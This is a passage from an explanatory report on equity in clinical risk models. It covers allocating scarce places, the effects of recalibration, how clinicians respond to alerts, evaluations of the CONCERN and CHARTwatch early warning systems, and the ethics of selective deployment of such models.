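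Groups A and B from the section on error rates show the difficulty. Each has 1,000 members, and a calibrated model gives a 30% risk to 200 people in group A and 600 in group B. If a care programme has 400 places for these 800 people, and the hospital draws lots because their risks are equal, 100 people in group A and 300 in group B get a place. The lottery is fair to each person, because everyone who qualifies has a 50% chance of a place, but it leaves 300 people in group B without help, compared with 100 in group A.

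Now suppose the programme prevents a quarter of events in group A and a third in group B. The hospital could allocate places by risk, by expected benefit (risk multiplied by the share of events the programme prevents), or equally between the groups.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Without a place, A | Without a place, B | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, with lots among equals | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 37.5 |
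| Expected benefit | 0 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Equal number for each group | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 35 |

Allocating by expected benefit prevents the most events, but it gives group A no places in order to prevent 2.5 more events. It can also penalise people for obstacles they already face. If the programme worked less well in group B because members had trouble getting to appointments, the same rule would fill group A's 200 places first. The hospital could do more good by paying for transport.

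Giving each group the same number of places leaves out two thirds of the qualifying patients in group B and none in group A, though it may seem fair because the groups are the same size. Sharing places in proportion to the number who qualify would again give 100 to group A and 300 to group B. Allocating by risk seems the best default without good evidence that the treatment works differently between groups. If there is good evidence of a large difference, ignoring expected benefit becomes harder to justify.

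A shortage of places also changes the effect of recalibration. Without a limit, raising group B's scores to their correct level takes no places from group A. With only 400 places, every place group B gains comes from group A. If the original model had given the 600 people in group B a score of 15%, all 200 people in group A would have received places, leaving 200 for group B. Correcting the scores moves 100 places from A to B. A single intercept correction for everyone would move none, because it keeps patients in the same order.

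### Do clinicians respond equally?

Hospitals often deliver advice as an alert in the patient's electronic record. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, examined 2,849,606 alerts shown to 512 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in New York primary care. Clinicians took a meaningful action, such as placing an order or recording a diagnosis, after 14.65% of the alerts. Most of the alerts were prompts about preventive care, so the study concerns how clinicians treat computer advice in general rather than risk scores.

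A response rate that low would limit what any correction could achieve. In the first section's example, recalibration moved 300 people in group B above the treatment threshold, 36 of whom would have the event. If doctors acted on 14.65% of the new recommendations, about 44 people would get the drug, including only about five of the 36.

Viswanadham and colleagues found no significant difference by patient race in how often clinicians acted on alerts, once they compared responses to the same alert and allowed for differences between clinicians. Without those adjustments, clinicians were about 2% less likely to act on an alert for a Black patient than for a White one, and more likely to act for Asian and Hispanic patients. Visit type mattered far more. Clinicians were 28% less likely to act at a follow-up visit, and 32% less likely at a visit for acute illness, than at a preventive visit.

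After allowing for the type of alert, the study found a small gap between women and men. Clinicians were about 6% less likely to act on alerts for women, or roughly nine fewer actions per 1,000 alerts. The mix of alerts also differed, with many more about screening for women, and clinicians acted on screening alerts less often than on preventive-care ones. The study estimates that this mix greatly reduced action for women. That estimate should be treated with caution because the same statistical model produced an odds ratio of about 10 to the power of 28 for one of the racial comparisons, which suggests that the model is unstable.

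The mix of alerts also differed by race. Relative to preventive-care alerts, Black patients were less than half as likely as White patients to trigger an alert about medication, and about two and a half times as likely to trigger one about social needs. Different needs may explain some of this, but if the alert rules miss some patients, equal responses to the alerts that do appear can't make up for it.

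*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) examines a system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, partly from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. A trial in four American hospitals randomised groups of patients to CONCERN or to usual care. Clinicians opened the detailed prediction screen about equally often regardless of the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or language. The risk of death in hospital was 36% lower with the system overall, and 58% lower among patients whose main language was not English. The benefit was significantly larger for these patients than for English speakers (p = 0.0082), although this was one of several comparisons.

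Whether clinicians open a screen is weaker evidence of equal treatment than whether they act on what it shows. But the trial was randomised and also compared deaths, so it is much better evidence than usage records alone that a warning system can help minority patients.

Far less is known about overrides and delays. Over 60% of the New York alerts had no record of how they ended, so Viswanadham and colleagues could not distinguish deliberate overrides from unread alerts. They measured whether clinicians acted but not how soon, and a late response to sepsis may be little better than none. They also cite a scoping review that found relatively few studies of decision support that examined equity.

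### CHARTwatch in Toronto

Few evaluations have followed a deployed model from its predictions to the care and outcomes of different groups. One that did examined CHARTwatch, a warning system for general medicine wards that predicts death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its development and use. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that nurses used its risk information to monitor patients and to decide which staff should care for which patients. To make decisions based on the score more uniform, the hospital also introduced a standard response to high-risk alerts, under which staff were to reassess the patient but could still use their judgement.

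In a 2025 paper summarised in *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues compared patients before and after the model's deployment, weighting them to make the two groups similar. The model detected a similar share of deteriorating patients regardless of age, sex, housing or neighbourhood. It raised more false alarms among the oldest patients, as expected in a higher-risk group.

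After deployment, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group, and prescribed more antibiotics. Prescriptions of glucocorticoids (steroid drugs) rose by a statistically significant amount in some groups, including men and people from neighbourhoods with more resources or fewer newcomers and racialised residents. Other patients may have missed out, or their prescriptions may have risen by as much but in groups too small for the change to reach significance.

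The most striking change was among patients experiencing homelessness. The share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should try to resuscitate the patient, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. According to the summary, this suggests that the standard response helped staff hold conversations they had previously missed. That is plausible, but an order can also limit treatment. To know whether the change was good for these patients, the hospital would have to check what the orders specified and whether they matched the patients' wishes.

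In the main evaluation of CHARTwatch, deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. No subgroup had a significant change, but this is weak evidence about whether the benefit was equal. Reliably detecting a fall of that size takes about 11,400 admissions in each period, and the evaluation had 13,649 general-medicine admissions across both. If homeless patients made up 5% of these, there would have been about 340 in each period, with around seven deaths before and five after at the overall death rates. Even a fall from seven deaths to one would not have been statistically significant.

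The researchers also had too few patients to examine combinations such as older women. They lacked reliable records of race and language, so they used neighbourhood as a substitute, which misclassifies people who differ from their neighbours. They had no data on how clinicians engaged with the alerts, so if one group had done worse, they could not have told whether doctors had ignored alerts for that group or the treatment had worked less well. Because the study compared two periods, other changes at the hospital between them may explain some of the results.

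### Trials of a correction

The CONCERN and CHARTwatch studies both compared using a model with not using one. A trial of whether a correction helps patients would have to give some hospitals the original model and others the corrected one, then compare outcomes in each subgroup. Such trials are hard to find. The tests of recalibration in Israel, New York and Singapore all used past records, as did the comparisons of fairness-aware training. Tseng and colleagues also distinguish tests on existing data from prospective studies in their 2026 review. Success on a developer's own test data shows that a method can reduce a measure of bias in that data, and testing at another institution provides stronger evidence, but neither replaces a prospective study in clinical use.

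Such a trial would have to be large. In the first section's group B, 120 of every 1,000 people have the event without treatment. If doctors treated everyone above the threshold with a drug that prevents a quarter of events among the people treated, 105 would have the event under the original model and 96 under the recalibrated one. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 17,500 people from group B under each model, and more if the trial randomised whole hospitals. If doctors treated only half of those above the threshold, the difference would halve and the trial would need about four times as many people.

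Smaller trials that measure treatment instead of events could show hospitals whether doctors respond to the corrected score. Recalibration should raise the share of group B above the threshold from 10% to 40%, and a trial of a few hundred patients would show whether prescriptions also rose. However, a rise in prescriptions benefits patients only if the corrected risks are accurate.

### Using a model only where it works

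If nobody can correct a model for some group, a hospital could stop using it for that group and keep using it for the groups it serves well. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) compares this option, called selective deployment, with two others. Delayed deployment withholds a model from everyone until it works for all groups, and expedited deployment gives it to everyone once it works for most people.

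Vandersluis and Savulescu's easier case is a breast cancer model from Cambridge, built on data from almost a million women and used only for women. About one man gets the disease for every hundred women, and it differs enough between the sexes that data on women are a poor guide to men. They argue that delaying the model would have deprived many women of a useful forecast without helping men. Men were no worse off than before when the model excluded them, and including them could have led to the wrong treatment.

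One objection to selective deployment is that it withholds a benefit from people who may already get worse care. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss this objection for melanoma, using Google's DermAssist app as an example. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model, and one of the 4,146 used to validate it, came from people with the darkest skin type. Google says it gathered more data before launching the app. The shortage of samples is partly explained by melanoma being rarer in dark skin, but poorer access to healthcare and a distrust of medical research encouraged by past abuses may also contribute. If so, excluding dark-skinned patients would add to a disadvantage they already have.

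They reply that a hospital can end a ban on emergency care by changing its policy, but can't create an accurate model that way when the data do not exist. They accept that the distinction is imperfect, since the data may be missing only because nobody made the effort to collect them, and a company as rich as Google has less excuse for that than a university. They think dark-skinned patients should have the app, and be told its error rates for people like them, if it does them more good than harm. If it does them more harm, they see a strong case for restricting it, provided that developers urgently collect the missing data and the excluded patients get extra services in the meantime.

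This test is better than requiring equal accuracy, since a model can be less accurate for one group and still improve that group's care. It is hard to apply to small groups because their benefit or harm cannot be estimated precisely. Excluding people from the model can also leave them worse off when appointments are scarce. If a clinic gives most of its appointments to patients the model flags, fewer remain for people the model never scores.

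Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings*, propose using the model for everyone, with safety nets in the clinical routine for under-represented groups. A clinic might, for example, have a dermatologist check every mole on dark skin that the model classifies as harmless. The proposal also includes continuing to improve the model with data from its use, including data on these groups that exclusion would not produce.

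The protection depends on whether staff have time to make these checks and are willing to overrule the model. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the care-management scores that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Requiring a second examination regardless of the score is therefore likely to protect patients better than relying on doctors to notice when the model is wrong.
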